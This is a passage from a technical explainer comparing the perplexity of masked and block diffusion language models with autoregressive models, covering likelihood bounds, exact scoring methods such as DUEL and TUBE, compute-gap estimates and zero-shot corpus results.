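| A bound above an exact score | Nothing |
| Two bounds from the same kind of diffusion | The lower bound is weak evidence of a lower perplexity |
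| Two bounds from different kinds of diffusion | Nothing |

If a diffusion model's perplexity bound is below an autoregressive model's exact perplexity, the diffusion model has the lower perplexity, because its true value cannot exceed the bound. On LAMBADA, a collection of passages from novels, Arriola and colleagues' autoregressive model scored 52.13 and MDLM at most 48.29. MDLM's bound is also lower on the PubMed papers, by 0.12 nats per token, which is hundreds of times the Monte Carlo noise that Sahoo and colleagues measured on LM1B. Neither paper reports the noise for these corpora, so it may be larger on PubMed, but it would have to be hundreds of times larger to account for the gap.

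Padded LM1B scores don't fully meet the condition that models be scored in the same way, because the padding shows an MDLM how long each sentence is. Even if an MDLM's padded score were lower than an autoregressive model's, the comparison would need checking.

When the bound is above the exact score, the true perplexity could be on either side. Sahoo and colleagues provide a close case from biology, with models of about half a million parameters that predict the letters of the human genome:

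| Model | Type | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Autoregressive | 3.067 |
| HyenaDNA | Autoregressive | 3.153 |
| MDLM | Masked diffusion | ≤ 3.199 |
| SEDD | Diffusion with estimated ratios | ≤ 3.216 |
| Plaid | Continuous diffusion | ≤ 3.240 |

All three diffusion models look worse than both autoregressive ones. But MDLM would be ahead of HyenaDNA if its bound were loose by 0.015 nats per token, and the bound in the "New York" example was loose by 0.11. MDLM's gap on OpenWebText is much larger, at 0.27 nats. It is reasonable to suspect that some of that gap is real, but the bound alone can't establish it.

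The table also doesn't show whether Plaid or MDLM has the lower true perplexity, because the models use different kinds of paths and their bounds may be loose by different amounts. Suppose one model has a true perplexity of 4.47 and a bound of 5.77, and another has a true perplexity and a bound of 5.00. The second model has the lower bound but the higher true perplexity.

The same reversal could happen between two masked diffusion models, since their networks' predictions may be inconsistent to different degrees. Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues still regard perplexity as informative within one kind of diffusion. That is a sensible working rule for similar networks with the same training recipe, because the gap between the bound and the exact likelihood is less likely to differ much. It is a weaker basis for comparing models such as MDLM and Eso-LM, a masked diffusion model whose network has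 access to fewer of the other tokens. Both use the same formula, but the gap could easily differ.

The bound is guaranteed only for a model that reveals tokens in random order. Turok and colleagues point out that large open models such as LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters, instead follow a fixed unmasking rule, such as first revealing the positions where the network is most confident. If the model in the first example always started with "York", its perplexity for "New York" would be 7.07, which is above the supposed upper bound of 5.00. If it always started with "New", its perplexity would be 3.54. However, a fixed rule allows only one route to any given text, so the evaluator doesn't have to average over orders.

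## How loose is the bound, and what remains of the gap to autoregressive models?

Replacing the bound with a tighter score removes between a fifth and three-quarters of the gap that separates masked and block diffusion models from the autoregressive model on OpenWebText. The share depends on the model and the order in which it reveals tokens. A gap of at least about 0.05 nats per token remains in every case.

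### Replaying a fixed unmasking rule

If a masked diffusion model follows a deterministic unmasking rule, it can produce a given text in only one order, so the average over all orders shrinks to a single term. Turok and colleagues turned this into a scoring method called DUEL, short for Deterministic Unmasking Exact Likelihood. It works on a trained masked diffusion model without any retraining:

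1. Hide every token and run the network.
2. Apply the unmasking rule to the network's predictions, which gives the position to reveal next.
3. Look up the probability that the network gives to the true token at that position, and add its logarithm to a running total.
4. Put the true token in place, run the network again, and continue until no token is hidden.

Generating a text takes the same steps as evaluating one, except that the model samples each token from its predictions, while the evaluator looks up the true token.

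A rule called greedy confidence reveals the position where the network's top guess has the highest probability. In the "New York" example, with both words hidden, the top guesses might be "The" at 15% for the first position and "of" at 6% for the second, so the rule picks the first position. The evaluator looks up the probability of "New" (0.10), reveals the word, and then looks up the probability of "York" (0.80). The text's probability is the product, 0.08, and its perplexity is 3.54.

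The rule for choosing which position to reveal next may depend only on the network's predictions and the tokens already revealed. Each step then divides the remaining probability among the possible tokens at one position, so the probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1. If an evaluator instead picked the best order for each text after seeing it, the probabilities would add up to more than 1 and the perplexity would come out too low.

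DUEL doesn't cover models that pick positions partly at random, for instance in proportion to confidence, or samplers that hide tokens again after revealing them. In both cases, several routes can lead to the same text, so computing its likelihood again requires summing over them.

If the rule reveals several tokens per step, DUEL is still exact, but for a model that predicts those tokens independently of each other. This can raise perplexity considerably. On the first 256 windows of the OpenWebText validation split, MDLM scored 22.78 when it revealed one token at a time and 116.64 when it revealed four neighbouring tokens at once. Sahoo and colleagues' bound for about five tokens per step was only 23.66, because their sampler scatters the tokens over the whole window, and distant words depend on each other far less than neighbouring ones do.

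DUEL is also slow, because it needs one run of the network per step, or 1,024 runs for a full window of an MDLM. Turok and colleagues measured 11.2 seconds per window on one GPU, against 0.0085 seconds for the usual bound. For 100,000 windows, about the size of OpenWebText's held-out part, DUEL would take 13 days and the bound 14 minutes. Block diffusion models can reuse their computations on finished blocks, so for them DUEL is only about 60 times slower than the bound. Turok and colleagues recommend DUEL for final evaluations and not for monitoring training.

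### DUEL's scores on the training corpora

Turok and colleagues rescored the models from Arriola and colleagues' tables, revealing one token at a time by greedy confidence within each block. MDLM and SEDD have no blocks, so for these two the evaluators chose blocks of four tokens. On OpenWebText, where the autoregressive model has a perplexity of 17.54, the results were:

| Model | Bound | DUEL | Gap with the bound (nats per token) | Gap with DUEL |
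|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEDD | ≤ 24.10 | 22.58 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| MDLM | ≤ 22.98 | 21.86 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Block diffusion, blocks of 4 | ≤ 20.73 | 19.73 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Block diffusion, blocks of 8 | ≤ 21.68 | 20.37 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Block diffusion, blocks of 16 | ≤ 22.27 | 20.76 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

DUEL lowers every score by 0.05 to 0.07 nats per token, which closes 18% to 30% of the gap to autoregressive models. (The paper reports 21% to 32% because it compares perplexities, not their logarithms.) On LM1B, MDLM's perplexity falls from at most 31.78 to 29.03, and that of block diffusion with blocks of four falls from at most 28.23 to 26.97. The autoregressive model's perplexity is 22.83, which is still 0.24 nats per token better than MDLM and 0.17 better than block diffusion.

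The networks are identical in both columns, so the improvement comes from the scoring. But it doesn't measure how loose the bound is, because the bound assumes a random order and DUEL scores an order chosen greedily by confidence. A poor ordering rule could even have given a DUEL score above the bound, as starting with "York" did in the two-word example.

The score depends on the rule for choosing which position to reveal next. On 1,000 held-out sequences, the model with blocks of 16 had a perplexity of 21.46 when it revealed each block from left to right, 22.04 with greedy confidence, and 22.35 with a rule that prefers positions where the top guess is far ahead of the runner-up. The bound on the same text was 23.52. Left-to-right order gives a loss about 0.03 nats per token lower than the greedy rule in the table.

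### Bracketing the likelihood under random order

To find out how far the ELBO is from the true log-likelihood while keeping the random order, *TUBE* (Ivanov, Kholkin and colleagues, 2026) adds an upper bound, the Tangent Upper Bound on Evidence. The ELBO never exceeds the true log-likelihood, so the true value must lie between the two bounds.

Their bound starts from a guess g at the probability p of a text. The logarithm is a curve that bends downwards, so a straight line that touches it at g lies above it everywhere else:

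log p ≤ log g + (p − g)/g

For "New York", p is 0.05. If the guess is 0.08, the right-hand side is −2.901, so the perplexity is at least 4.26. The ordinary bound shows that it is at most 5.00, and the true perplexity is 4.47. If the guess were exactly 0.05, the lower bound would equal the true perplexity.

The evaluator doesn't know p and so estimates it by averaging the text's probability over some random orders. Errors above and below the true value cancel out on average because p is outside the logarithm on the right-hand side. Ivanov and colleagues got the tightest results when the guess g was also an average, taken over a separate set of random orders from the same network. The gap was much wider when the guess was an autoregressive model's probability.

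Older methods for the same purpose take a logarithm after averaging, which can make their lower limits invalid. On block diffusion with blocks of four, where the exact perplexity was 18.46, two of them gave lower limits of 18.55 and 18.76, both above the exact value. A third gave 17.50, which is valid but too low to show that the diffusion model is worse than the autoregressive model, whose perplexity is 17.54.

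The exact 18.46 needed no bounds at all. Four tokens have only 24 possible orders, so Ivanov and colleagues computed the probability of every block under each one and averaged. Wider blocks have too many orders, and there they report a bracket. They computed its upper end by averaging over 64 or 128 random orders before taking the logarithm:

| Block size | Bound from single orders | True perplexity under random order | Gap to the autoregressive model (nats per token) |
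|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ≤ 21.36 | 18.46 | 0.05 |
| 8 | ≤ 22.18 | 18.67 to 19.24 | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| 16 | ≤ 22.81 | 18.47 to 19.30 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

For blocks of four, the slack is 0.146 nats per token, or 0.58 nats per block. If the log-probabilities of the different orders follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.1 nats. The network would then typically assign the same four tokens about three times as much probability in one order as in another.

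The table also helps explain why the published perplexities rise with block size. The single-order bound rises by 0.066 nats between blocks of 4 and blocks of 16, but the true log perplexity rises by at most 0.045. At least about a third of the apparent penalty for wider blocks, and possibly all of it, therefore comes from the looseness of the bound.

On LM1B, where Ivanov and colleagues trained their own networks, the looseness of the bound explained less of the gap than on OpenWebText. With blocks of four, the single-order bound was 28.95, the exact perplexity 26.45 and the autoregressive perplexity 22.46. The remaining gap between the exact and autoregressive results is 0.16 nats per token, three times as large as on OpenWebText. Token order may have little to do with this remaining gap. Arriola and colleagues' model with single-token blocks has only one possible order, yet it was also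 0.11 nats behind its autoregressive counterpart on LM1B until they changed the masking in training.

TUBE is practical only for block models. The evaluator needs a guess reasonably close to the true probability because the error grows quickly when the guess is too low. If the true probability is ten times the guess, the bound is off by 6.7 nats. For a whole window of 1,024 tokens, the probability is a product of that many small numbers, so a guess could easily be wrong by a factor of 10^20, which would make the bound worthless. The evaluation also covers only 100 batches of validation text.

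### Two likelihoods for one network

Turok and colleagues and Ivanov and colleagues both scored the published OpenWebText model with blocks of four. One method gives 19.73 and the other 18.46, and both scores are exact. They differ because the same network defines a different probability distribution over texts for each unmasking order:

| How the block-of-four model is scored | Perplexity | Nats per token above the autoregressive model | Share of the gap removed |
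|---|---|---|---|
| Usual bound | ≤ 20.73 | 0.17 | – |
| Exact, most confident position first | 19.73 | 0.12 | 30% |
| Exact, random order | 18.46 | 0.05 | 69% |
| Autoregressive model | 17.54 | 0 | – |

The share in the third row would be 74% with the looser bound of 21.36 that Ivanov and colleagues measured. Only this row measures slack in the strict sense, since the usual bound also assumes a random order.

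The random order does better because its probability is an average over 24 orders, much like the combined prediction of 24 different models. If one order gives the true text a very low probability, the others make up for it. The greedy rule uses only one order, which is better than a typical one by 0.05 nats per token, while averaging improves on a typical order by 0.12.

The two scores come from different amounts of text, but this probably doesn't explain the difference between them. When a model reveals all four tokens of a block at once, there is only one route, so both methods measure the same quantity. Ivanov and colleagues got 97.78 on their 100 batches, and Turok and colleagues got 106.10 on 256 sequences, 9% higher. Those 256 sequences are harder than the full split, since their greedy score is 21.09, which is 7% higher than the full split's 19.73. The 100 batches therefore seem to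 be about as hard as the full split.

In their abstracts, Turok and colleagues conclude that masked diffusion models are more competitive than the ELBO suggests, while Ivanov and colleagues conclude that autoregressive models "still dominate in likelihood". Both conclusions are right about these models, because the first compares a diffusion model's corrected score with its old one and the second compares the corrected score with the autoregressive model's. DUEL understates how loose the bound was, because it switches to an order that fits the held-out text less well than a random one.

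The remaining gap also depends on the baseline. Deschenaux and Gulcehre's stronger autoregressive model has a perplexity of 16.7, which would put the 18.46 result 0.10 nats behind instead of 0.05. Although random order gives a better likelihood, developers of large masked diffusion models avoid random unmasking when generating text because it lowers the quality of the output.

### Averaging over orders in whole windows

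Without blocks, there are too many orders to enumerate, but an evaluator can still compute an importance-weighted estimate from many random orders. The obstacle is compute, because an ordinary masked diffusion model needs one network run for every token in every order.

Sahoo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Esoteric Language Models*, remove most of this computation by redesigning the network. Their Eso-LMs shuffle the tokens into the order in which they are unmasked, and each token depends only on those before it in that order. A single run therefore gives the probability of the whole text under one order. The researchers proved that the estimate improves, on average, as the number of orders K grows, and converges to the exact likelihood as K goes to infinity. They used 5,000 orders on LM1B and 1,000 on OpenWebText. On LM1B they also scored an ordinary MDLM with 1,000 orders, which takes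 128,000 network runs for each 128-token window.

| Model and corpus | Usual bound | Importance-weighted score | Autoregressive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM, LM1B | ≤ 31.78 | 26.82 | 22.83 |
| Eso-LM, diffusion only, LM1B | ≤ 36.12 | 31.65 | 21.86 |
| Eso-LM, diffusion only, OpenWebText | ≤ 30.06 | 29.31 | 17.78 |

About 0.17 of the 0.33 nats per token separating MDLM from the autoregressive model on LM1B disappears, or roughly half the gap. As with blocks of four on OpenWebText, averaging over random orders gives a lower perplexity than the greedy confidence order, which scored 29.03 under DUEL.

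The importance-weighted scores appear in a column headed "Exact", but with a limited K they are still upper bounds. The remaining error is probably small on short LM1B windows and could be large on OpenWebText. Sahoo, Yang and colleagues found that the loss on one OpenWebText sequence varied between random orders with a standard deviation of 0.03 nats per token, or about 31 nats over 1,024 tokens. With this much variation, 1,000 draws would almost certainly miss the few orders that dominate the true average. The full correction for the Eso-LM is therefore at least the drop from 30.06 to 29.31, and its true perplexity may be well below 29.31.

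An Eso-LM's likelihood takes less compute than an MDLM's, but the model can use less context for each prediction. On LM1B, even its importance-weighted score of 31.65 is barely below MDLM's loose bound.

The researchers also trained hybrids that generate some of the tokens by diffusion and fill in the rest from left to right. Generating an eighth of the tokens by diffusion gives a perplexity of 23.02 on LM1B, down from a bound of 26.29. Generating a sixteenth gives 22.39, which would beat the usual autoregressive baseline of 22.83, but not the 21.86 that Sahoo, Yang and colleagues got by giving the autoregressive model the same extra layers as the diffusion networks. Against this stronger baseline, MDLM's remaining gap on LM1B is 0.20 nats instead of 0.16.

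Deschenaux and Gulcehre's model trained on mixed block sizes gets closest to its autoregressive baseline on OpenWebText, with a perplexity of at most 17.5 against 16.7. They changed the model as well as the score to get this result. They define the model's probability for a text as an equally weighted average over five block sizes. One of the five is a block of a single token, which is ordinary left-to-right prediction. The average is at least a fifth of the left-to-right probability, so averaging adds at most ln 5, or 1.61 nats, to the loss for the whole window. Over 1,024 tokens, that raises the perplexity by at most 0.16%. The 17.5 may therefore mostly reflect how well the network predicts from left to right, however well it does with larger blocks.

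### Sixteen times the compute, or nine?

The best-known estimate of the gap is in units of computation. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text*, trained autoregressive and masked diffusion models on SlimPajama, a mixed corpus of 627 billion tokens. They fixed five training budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^20 arithmetic operations and trained models of several sizes at each one. A smaller model can train on more text for the same budget, so there is a best size in between. They fitted a curve through the validation losses at each budget, took its lowest point, and fitted a power law to the five best losses:

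loss = constant × compute^(−a)

Nie and colleagues found that masked diffusion models needed about 16 times as much compute as autoregressive models to reach the same loss. They scored the diffusion models with the bound, so some of that factor could come from the bound being loose.

Turok and colleagues downloaded the same models and repeated the analysis on up to 800 held-out sequences. The bound again gave a factor of about 16. They then rescored the diffusion models with DUEL, revealing one token at a time from left to right, and left the rest of the procedure unchanged:

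| Compute (operations) | Autoregressive loss | Diffusion loss, bound | Diffusion loss, DUEL | Compute gap, bound | Compute gap, DUEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^18 | 2.918 | 3.449 | 3.398 | 14.6× | 10.0× |
| 3 × 10^19 | 2.620 | 3.110 | 3.044 | 15.3× | 9.6× |
| 10^20 | 2.436 | 2.897 | 2.825 | 15.9× | 9.4× |

At the largest budget, DUEL lowers the diffusion loss by only 0.072 nats, or 2.5%, but shrinks the compute gap by 41%, because loss falls very slowly with compute. The fitted exponent a is about 0.065, so doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 4%, and a 2.5% improvement has the same effect as about 50% more compute. That alone would reduce the compute gap from a factor of 15.9 to about 10.7. The rest of the reduction comes from the fit, which gives the DUEL scores a slightly steeper curve (0.0661 instead of 0.0626).

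The same arithmetic makes the improvement look larger than it is. The gap falls from 4.0 to 3.2 doublings of compute, but only from 0.46 to 0.39 nats per token, so about 84% of the difference in loss remains.

The factor of 10 at the smallest budget is well supported, because the trained models cover it directly. The best autoregressive loss at 6 × 10^18 operations is 2.918, and diffusion models reach 2.908 under DUEL with ten times the compute. The factor of 9.4 at the largest budget is an extrapolation, because it refers to a diffusion model trained with almost 10^21 operations, and the curves were fitted to models trained with at most 10^20. In the table, the DUEL gap narrows with scale while the bound's gap widens, but five budgets can't establish the DUEL trend. The DUEL exponent differs from the autoregressive one (0.0645) by only 0.0016, and each has a standard error of about 0.001.

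Left-to-right unmasking makes the likelihoods easy to compare, but it uses the diffusion model as a slow autoregressive model that runs the whole network once for every token. The factor of nine therefore doesn't describe the fast, parallel generation that makes diffusion attractive, and a model that reveals several tokens per step would have a higher loss. Averaging over random orders might also make the factor smaller. It gave lower perplexities than DUEL's greedy rule on OpenWebText blocks and on LM1B, and the same may be true of the models that Nie and colleagues trained, but that average is impractical to compute with windows of 2,048 tokens.

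## How is zero-shot perplexity measured on unseen corpora?

Researchers who train small models on OpenWebText now measure zero-shot perplexity on seven standard corpora. The autoregressive model has the lowest perplexity on four of them, and diffusion models have the lowest on the other three. Several of these corpora contain text very unlike web pages. The same gap in points can be large on one corpus and small on another.

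### What did the GPT-2 report score?

The suite grew out of the report that introduced GPT-2, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019). The team trained four models, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on about 8 million web pages, then scored them on eight existing benchmarks without training them on any of those benchmarks. The largest model beat the best earlier result on seven of the eight.

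They could use almost any benchmark because GPT-2's tokenizer can represent every string, so it doesn't need lower-casing or an unknown-word symbol. To make the results comparable with earlier ones, they divided the total penalty by the unit that was customary for each benchmark, usually words:

| Benchmark | Best earlier result | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
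| Penn Treebank | 46.54 | 65.85 | 35.76 |
| WikiText-2 | 39.14 | 29.41 | 18.34 |
| WikiText-103 | 18.3 | 37.50 | 17.48 |
| LAMBADA | 99.8 | 35.13 | 8.63 |
| LM1B | 21.8 | 75.20 | 42.16 |

GPT-2 did worse than earlier models only on LM1B. Radford and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's size, which gives models trained on it an advantage, and to its shuffled sentences, which leave no long-range structure for GPT-2 to use.

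Many benchmark files differ from ordinary prose because their creators separated punctuation and contractions from words ("do n't") and replaced rare words with an unknown-word symbol, which occurs only 26 times in the 40 billion bytes of GPT-2's training text. Radford and colleagues therefore wrote de-tokenizers, programs that turn such text into something closer to normal writing before the model reads it. Unlike lower-casing, this conversion is invertible, meaning that each cleaned-up text corresponds to exactly one original, so the probability of one can serve as the probability of the other.

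The de-tokenizers lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. On WikiText-103, GPT-2 beat the best earlier result by only 0.8 points, so if the reduction there was within the reported range, it would not have set the record without its de-tokenizer. Radford and colleagues call the step a simple form of domain adaptation. The model gets no further training, but someone has studied the corpus and adjusted its text to suit the model.

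WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 share the same held-out Wikipedia articles and differ mainly in how many rare words are replaced by the unknown-word symbol. The smallest GPT-2 had a perplexity of 29.41 on WikiText-2 and 37.50 on WikiText-103, a difference of 0.24 nats per word. Since the articles are the same, the difference must come from how the text was prepared or scored.

### The seven corpora

Today's suite keeps four of GPT-2's benchmarks and adds news items and scientific papers:

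| Corpus | Contents | Oddities |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | *Wall Street Journal* articles | Lower-case, no punctuation, the letter N in place of numbers, an unknown-word symbol for everything outside a 10,000-word vocabulary |
| WikiText | Well-rated Wikipedia articles | Spaces around punctuation, equals signs around headings, an unknown-word symbol in some versions |
| LM1B | Single news sentences | Shuffled order, spaces around punctuation |
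| LAMBADA | Short passages from novels | Lower-case; people can guess the last word only if they have read the whole passage |
| AG News | Headlines with a sentence or two of summary | Leftover web code in place of some apostrophes |
| PubMed | Biomedical papers | Lower-case, placeholders for citations and formulas |
| ArXiv | Papers from physics, mathematics and computer science | The same, with many more formulas |

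Arriola and colleagues join the texts of each corpus without end tokens between them, then cut the result into windows of 1,024 tokens. A window therefore holds more than thirty unrelated sentences from LM1B or about a dozen passages from LAMBADA, but usually part of a single paper from PubMed or ArXiv. The scores are for validation splits where they exist. AG News has only training and test splits, so its score presumably comes from the test split.

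Some scores on LM1B and LAMBADA shouldn't be compared directly. On LM1B, the zero-shot score of 51.14 is for text with capital letters, split by GPT-2's tokenizer, while the in-domain score of 22.83 is for lower-case text, split by BERT's. The difference between them therefore doesn't measure how much worse a model does on an unfamiliar corpus. On LAMBADA, the GPT-2 report describes the task as predicting the last word of a passage, whereas the current suite scores every token, so the smallest GPT-2's 35.13 and the current autoregressive model's 52.13 measure performance on different tasks.

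Penn Treebank scores in the GPT-2 report can't be compared directly with those in today's suite either. The smallest GPT-2 has a perplexity of 65.85 per word, while the suite's autoregressive model, which is about the same size and trained on similar web pages, has 81.07 per token. Almost every word takes at least one token, so the suite model's perplexity per word must be at least about 81. On LM1B, by contrast, the two models' scores would match if the text had 1.10 tokens per word, which is plausible. The Penn Treebank gap is therefore more likely to come from how each team formatted the text than from model quality.

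### What do the scores look like?

These are Arriola and colleagues' results for models trained on OpenWebText. A negative number in the last two columns means that MDLM's bound is below the autoregressive model's exact perplexity.

| Corpus | Autoregressive | MDLM | Block diffusion, blocks of 4 | MDLM's gap in points | MDLM's gap in nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 81.07 | ≤ 90.96 | ≤ 96.81 | 9.89 | 0.12 |
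| WikiText | 25.32 | ≤ 33.22 | ≤ 31.31 | 7.90 | 0.27 |
| LM1B | 51.14 | ≤ 64.94 | ≤ 60.88 | 13.80 | 0.24 |
| AG News | 52.11 | ≤ 62.78 | ≤ 61.67 | 10.67 | 0.19 |
| LAMBADA | 52.13 | ≤ 48.29 | ≤ 50.03 | −3.84 | −0.08 |
| PubMed | 48.59 | ≤ 43.13 | ≤ 42.52 | −5.46 | −0.12 |
| ArXiv | 41.22 | ≤ 37.89 | ≤ 39.20 | −3.33 | −0.08 |

The autoregressive model has lower perplexity on the first four corpora and higher perplexity on the last three. By the rules for bounds, only the last three results are certain. Text length doesn't explain the split, because LAMBADA consists of short, unrelated passages, like LM1B and AG News, but the autoregressive model has higher perplexity on it.

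### From points to nats

To convert a gap between two perplexities on the same corpus into nats per token, take the logarithm of their ratio:

gap in nats = ln(PPL₁ / PPL₂)

MDLM trails by 9.89 points on Penn Treebank (90.96 against 81.07) and by 7.90 points on WikiText (33.22 against 25.32). In nats, however, the gap is more than twice as large on WikiText, at ln(33.22/25.32) = 0.27 compared with ln(90.96/81.07) = 0.12 on Penn Treebank. This is because one point of perplexity equals about 1/PPL nats, which is 0.012 nats at a perplexity of 81 and 0.040 at 25.

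Averaging perplexities over corpora has the same problem, because the corpora with the highest perplexities dominate the average. Across all seven corpora, MDLM has a mean perplexity of 54.46 and block diffusion has 54.63, so MDLM looks slightly better. If we average nats per token instead, block diffusion is ahead by 0.003. The order flips because block diffusion is 5.85 points worse on Penn Treebank, a gap that weighs heavily in the first average but amounts to only 0.06 nats in the second. Neither lead is large enough to matter, but the ranking can depend on the unit.

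Averaging nats is sounder, but the result still depends on which corpora are in the suite. Replacing Penn Treebank with another collection of scientific papers would probably make diffusion models look better.

### Do exact scores change the picture?

Turok and colleagues rescored three diffusion models on all seven corpora with DUEL, using the greedy-confidence rule and blocks of four:

| Corpus | Autoregressive | SEDD | MDLM | Block diffusion, blocks of 4 |
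|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 81.07 | 91.56 | 87.57 | 83.94 |
| WikiText | 25.32 | 31.63 | 30.97 | 29.43 |
| LM1B | 51.14 | 64.39 | 60.94 | 57.98 |
| AG News | 52.11 | 63.78 | 59.81 | 56.73 |
| LAMBADA | 52.13 | 46.01 | 48.42 | 48.56 |
| PubMed | 48.59 | 39.31 | 41.96 | 41.41 |
| ArXiv | 41.22 | 35.48 | 37.57 | 38.11 |

DUEL lowers 20 of the 21 diffusion scores. The exception is MDLM on LAMBADA, where the score rises from a bound of 48.29 to 48.42 with DUEL. The score can rise because the bound assumes a random order.

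The autoregressive model is still ahead on the same four corpora, but by less. Block diffusion's gap shrinks most on Penn Treebank, from 0.18 to 0.03 nats per token. On OpenWebText, averaging over random orders gave the block diffusion model a log perplexity 0.07 nats per token lower than DUEL did. With the same improvement on Penn Treebank, its perplexity would be about 78.5, better than the autoregressive model's. The gaps on the other three corpora are 0.08 to 0.15 nats per token, so this correction alone wouldn't close them.

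Rescoring changes the order of the diffusion models more than their standing against the autoregressive model. SEDD had the worst bound of the three on PubMed and ArXiv, but it has the best exact score on both, and on LAMBADA. On PubMed, its exact score is 0.16 nats per token below its bound, compared with 0.04 for MDLM. Choosing a model by its bound would therefore be wrong here, although DUEL's ranking also applies to one particular unmasking rule.

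### Does Duo beat autoregressive models on three corpora?

Duo is a uniform-state diffusion model, whose noise consists of random words. Its developers, Sahoo, Deschenaux and colleagues (2025), report that it has a lower zero-shot perplexity than an autoregressive model on 3 of the 7 corpora:

| Corpus | Autoregressive | Duo | MDLM | Duo's lead in nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 51.28 | ≤ 49.78 | ≤ 47.52 | 0.03 |
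| PubMed | 49.01 | ≤ 44.48 | ≤ 41.89 | 0.10 |
| ArXiv | 41.73 | ≤ 40.39 | ≤ 37.37 | 0.03 |

The claim follows from the numbers, because Duo's bound is below the exact score in each case. The claim is cautious, since Duo could also be ahead on some of the other four corpora. On Penn Treebank, for example, its bound is 89.35 and the exact score is 82.05, but nobody knows how much of that difference is due to the bound being loose.

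MDLM beats the same autoregressive model on the same three corpora by larger margins, so the result is new only for uniform-state models. Two earlier uniform-state models, SEDD Uniform and UDLM, have perplexity bounds above the autoregressive score on all seven corpora.

Zero-shot comparisons also depend on the strength of the baseline. Sahoo, Deschenaux and colleagues compared Duo with autoregressive scores copied from the paper that introduced MDLM. Deschenaux and Gulcehre later trained an autoregressive model that was 0.05 nats per token better on OpenWebText. If that model kept its advantage on other corpora, Duo would lose its leads on LAMBADA and ArXiv and keep only the one on PubMed.

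The same paper counts Duo as better than SEDD's masked version on 4 of the 7 corpora and better than MDLM on one. These comparisons are much weaker because the bounds come from different kinds of diffusion. Duo's bound is 49.78 against SEDD's 49.86 on LAMBADA, and 44.48 against 44.53 on PubMed. These differences of 0.002 and 0.001 nats would be too small to interpret even if the bounds were comparable.

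*Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (Zekri, Uscidda and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of its models, which adds noise by replacing tokens with related ones, has the lowest zero-shot perplexity on Penn Treebank, WikiText and LM1B. In the tables above, the autoregressive model has the lowest perplexity on all three.

The bound uses a single noised copy of the text, a "snapshot", instead of a sequence of noising steps. It has two terms, one for the noised copy and one for restoring the text from it. With very little noise, the second term is close to zero because the copy already contains the text. A score that left out the first term could therefore fall far below the true perplexity. Before comparing such a score with an autoregressive one, a reader should check that it includes both terms.

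### Do scores agree between papers?

MDLM's zero-shot scores appear in several papers. The table has the original scores from 2024, as reprinted by Sahoo, Deschenaux and colleagues, and two later sets:

| Corpus | Original (2024) | Arriola and colleagues | Turok and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 95.26 | 90.96 | 90.96 |
| WikiText | 32.83 | 33.22 | 33.22 |
| LM1B | 67.01 | 64.94 | 64.94 |
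| AG News | 61.15 | 62.78 | 62.78 |
| LAMBADA | 47.52 | 48.29 | 48.29 |
| PubMed | 41.89 | 43.13 | 43.64 |
| ArXiv | 37.37 | 37.89 | 38.35 |

The score changes by up to 0.05 nats per token between the first two columns, sometimes up and sometimes down. SEDD's score changes more on AG News, by 0.09 nats, as its bound goes from 62.09 to 67.82. The autoregressive model's scores change by at most 0.02. Published MDLM scores on OpenWebText itself agree to within 0.01 nats, so zero-shot scores are harder to reproduce than in-domain ones.

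Part of the explanation may be that the models are not the same. Arriola and colleagues retrained their baselines without start and end tokens for some experiments, and it isn't clear which version they used for the zero-shot table. Random masking is another possible cause, especially on Penn Treebank, whose validation set has only about 70,000 words and fills fewer than a hundred windows. If the loss rose from 1.0 to 5.6 nats as more of the text was masked, drawing one independent masking rate per window would make the score vary by about 0.14 nats from run to run. That is more than the gap between MDLM and the autoregressive model on Penn Treebank. The low-discrepancy sampler removes most of this noise, but the choice of masked tokens still adds some.

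The second and third columns agree to two decimals on five corpora. New random masks would be unlikely to produce such close agreement, so these are probably the same measurements and don't count as a replication. On PubMed and ArXiv, MDLM's and SEDD's bounds are all 0.012 nats higher in the later paper. Chance is unlikely to produce four equal shifts, so something in the scoring must have changed, perhaps the portion of the PubMed and ArXiv papers that the evaluators used.

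These discrepancies affect close comparisons between diffusion models, but not the split between four and three, which is the same in all three papers. Taking Duo's score from one paper and SEDD's from another could put either model ahead on LAMBADA, AG News or ArXiv, depending on the papers chosen.

### LLaDA and Llama 3

All the models so far are tiny. Turok and colleagues also scored two with 8 billion parameters, the masked diffusion model LLaDA-8B and Meta's autoregressive Llama3-8B, on three of the corpora:

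| Corpus | Llama3-8B | LLaDA-8B, bound | LLaDA-8B, DUEL | Gap with DUEL (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 7.94 | ≤ 15.29 | 14.50 | 0.60 |
| LAMBADA | 32.40 | ≤ 39.04 | 36.00 | 0.11 |
| AG News | 41.29 | ≤ 85.17 | 78.91 | 0.65 |

LLaDA does much worse than Llama 3 in the last column of the table, but the two models differ in training data and compute, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diffusion. Turok and colleagues include Llama 3 only as a reference point and don't calculate a gap for this pair. The small models are easier to compare because they have the same training data and nearly the same network. Under DUEL, MDLM trails the small autoregressive model by 0.20 nats on WikiText and 0.14 on AG News, and is ahead on LAMBADA.

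The two models also have different tokenizers, so their perplexities per token are not in the same unit. Only the two LLaDA columns can be compared directly, because they use the same network and the same text. Replacing the bound with DUEL lowers LLaDA's perplexity by 5% to 8%, or 0.05 to 0.08 nats per token, about as much as it lowered the small models' scores on OpenWebText.

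## What does a good zero-shot score show about generalisation?

A good zero-shot score shows that a model predicts one file better than the models it is compared with. It is weak evidence that the model predicts new kinds of text well in general, because the usual corpora differ in how predictable they are, may share text with the training data, and partly duplicate each other. None of them tests a model on text newer than its training data.

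### Four claims

When researchers say that a model generalises, they can mean any of four things:

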